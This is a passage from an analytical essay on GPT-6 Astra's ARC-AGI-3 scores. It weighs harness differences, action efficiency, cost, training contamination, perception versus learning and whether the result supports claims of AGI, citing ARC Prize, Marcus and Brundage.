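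Astra's score with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness is also 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. If the no-reasoning setting switches off private reasoning, there would be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the improvement must come from compaction or some other difference. Running the games with one feature on at a time would help to explain the improvement.

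A harness can also contain strategies for particular games, which is a more serious problem for the evaluator. ARC Prize's paper reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers developed the harness on three public games, so part of its success came from human insight into games of that kind. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of the model's own ability than Opus 4.6's 97.1%.

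### Fewer actions than the human baseline

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. News reports often give the 96% together with the 99.9% score, which came from a different run at high effort. ARC Prize does not give equivalent figures for the Standard harness.

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. It had expected a gap in action efficiency between people and AI to remain even after models could finish the games. This finding is the one that bears most directly on Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player some experience of the game.

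Astra's notes support the idea that it worked out the rules. In them, it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the steps of its plans. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it wrote small programs for navigating a maze and predicting the movements of guards. ARC Prize warns against comparing those runs with those of people, who had no scratch pad or code.

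Action counts don't include the computing Astra did between moves, when it could reason for as long as its settings allowed. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. The 96% figure therefore shows that Astra needed little interaction with the games, but it doesn't show that Astra learned them at low cost.

The counts also leave out what Astra learned before it saw the games. In Chollet's formula, practice on similar games would count as experience and lower the result. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, unless some leaked, but it doesn't prevent a developer from training the model on thousands of similar games. By September, developers had been able to use the 25 public games as a guide for about six months. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, and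 such training would have been less useful because the hidden games have unfamiliar mechanics. Still, the foundation's suspicions about ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are a good reason to ask OpenAI what Astra trained on.

### Whether the games test learning or perception

Another possibility is that the early models learned well enough but had trouble interpreting the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although a preview of the model had scored only 0.40% on the hidden games, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. Some of the puzzles depend on spatial relations, so the rewriting could not preserve the rules exactly, and the text versions may have been easier in other ways too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) goes further, claiming in its title that "perception, not planning" governs performance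 on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize drew the opposite conclusion from the Duke harness, reasoning that Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the screen because it could score 97.1% on a game with the right strategy. This argument is persuasive for that game, but a model may read some screens much better than others.

If perception was a large part of the difficulty, some of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% came from reading the grids better. Running Astra and an older model on both the original games and carefully matched text versions would help separate gains in perception from gains in learning.

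### From a score to "the AGI era"

OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), Brockman said at the launch that it was not unreasonable to believe that we are now in the AGI era, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard, who calls Astra "proto-AGI", points out that Brockman was making a historical claim and not reporting a measurement. If the claim is about how people will look back on Astra, no test result from September could confirm or refute it.

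ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks. ARC Prize says its standard has not changed, because it made clear at the benchmark's release that saturating it would not prove AGI. But ARC Prize's paper said the official leaderboard was meant to help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, so ARC Prize is partly responsible for people reading the scores that way.

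ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's result is strong evidence for that ability in one family of small, turn-based games. Extending the result to "any skill" assumes that a system that learns these games quickly would also learn bookkeeping or a new language quickly, which the benchmark does not test.

Results on other tests give some reason for doubt. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. It made fewer false statements on a knowledge test but did worse on a test weighted by economic value. Artificial Analysis soon replaced this version of the index with a harder one, so the ranking may have changed. A defender of Chollet's approach could reply that these tests measure skills a model already has, so its scores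 need not rise when it gets better at learning. That is fair, but it means the case for Astra as a general learner rests on very few tests.

The score is also weak evidence of whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

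### The criteria of Marcus and Brundage

Someone who wants evidence of breadth could use a list of very different tasks. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solving original puzzles in it
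- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check
- writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality with little or no human involvement

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant mainly to the second task, and only partly, because commercial video games are usually much larger and often require fast reactions. The list is a better test of breadth than any one benchmark, but some tasks are far beyond most people. A system that could not write a Pulitzer-quality book might still have abilities as broad as an ordinary adult's, so failing the bet would not show that it lacked general intelligence.

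Marcus's (2026) *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance, but not proof of AGI. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he found Astra's shorthand "extraordinarily" vindicating. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is.

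Marcus has a stake in this interpretation too. Neat notes also don't prove that the model relies on them. To check, an evaluator could change one rule or position in Astra's notes halfway through a game. If Astra's next moves follow the altered note, the notes are guiding its play. Otherwise, it may be using its hidden reasoning or the current screen. To test robustness, the evaluator could change a game's mechanics partway through and compare how many actions Astra and people need to adapt.

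Results from December add little to the case for AGI. Faisal reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter, but GPT-6 Astra had already scored close to 100% with one. He also reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That score is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, because the competition uses different hidden games and its own rules. Entrants can also build their systems specifically for the contest, so a system could score high on unfamiliar ARC games without being able to learn much else.
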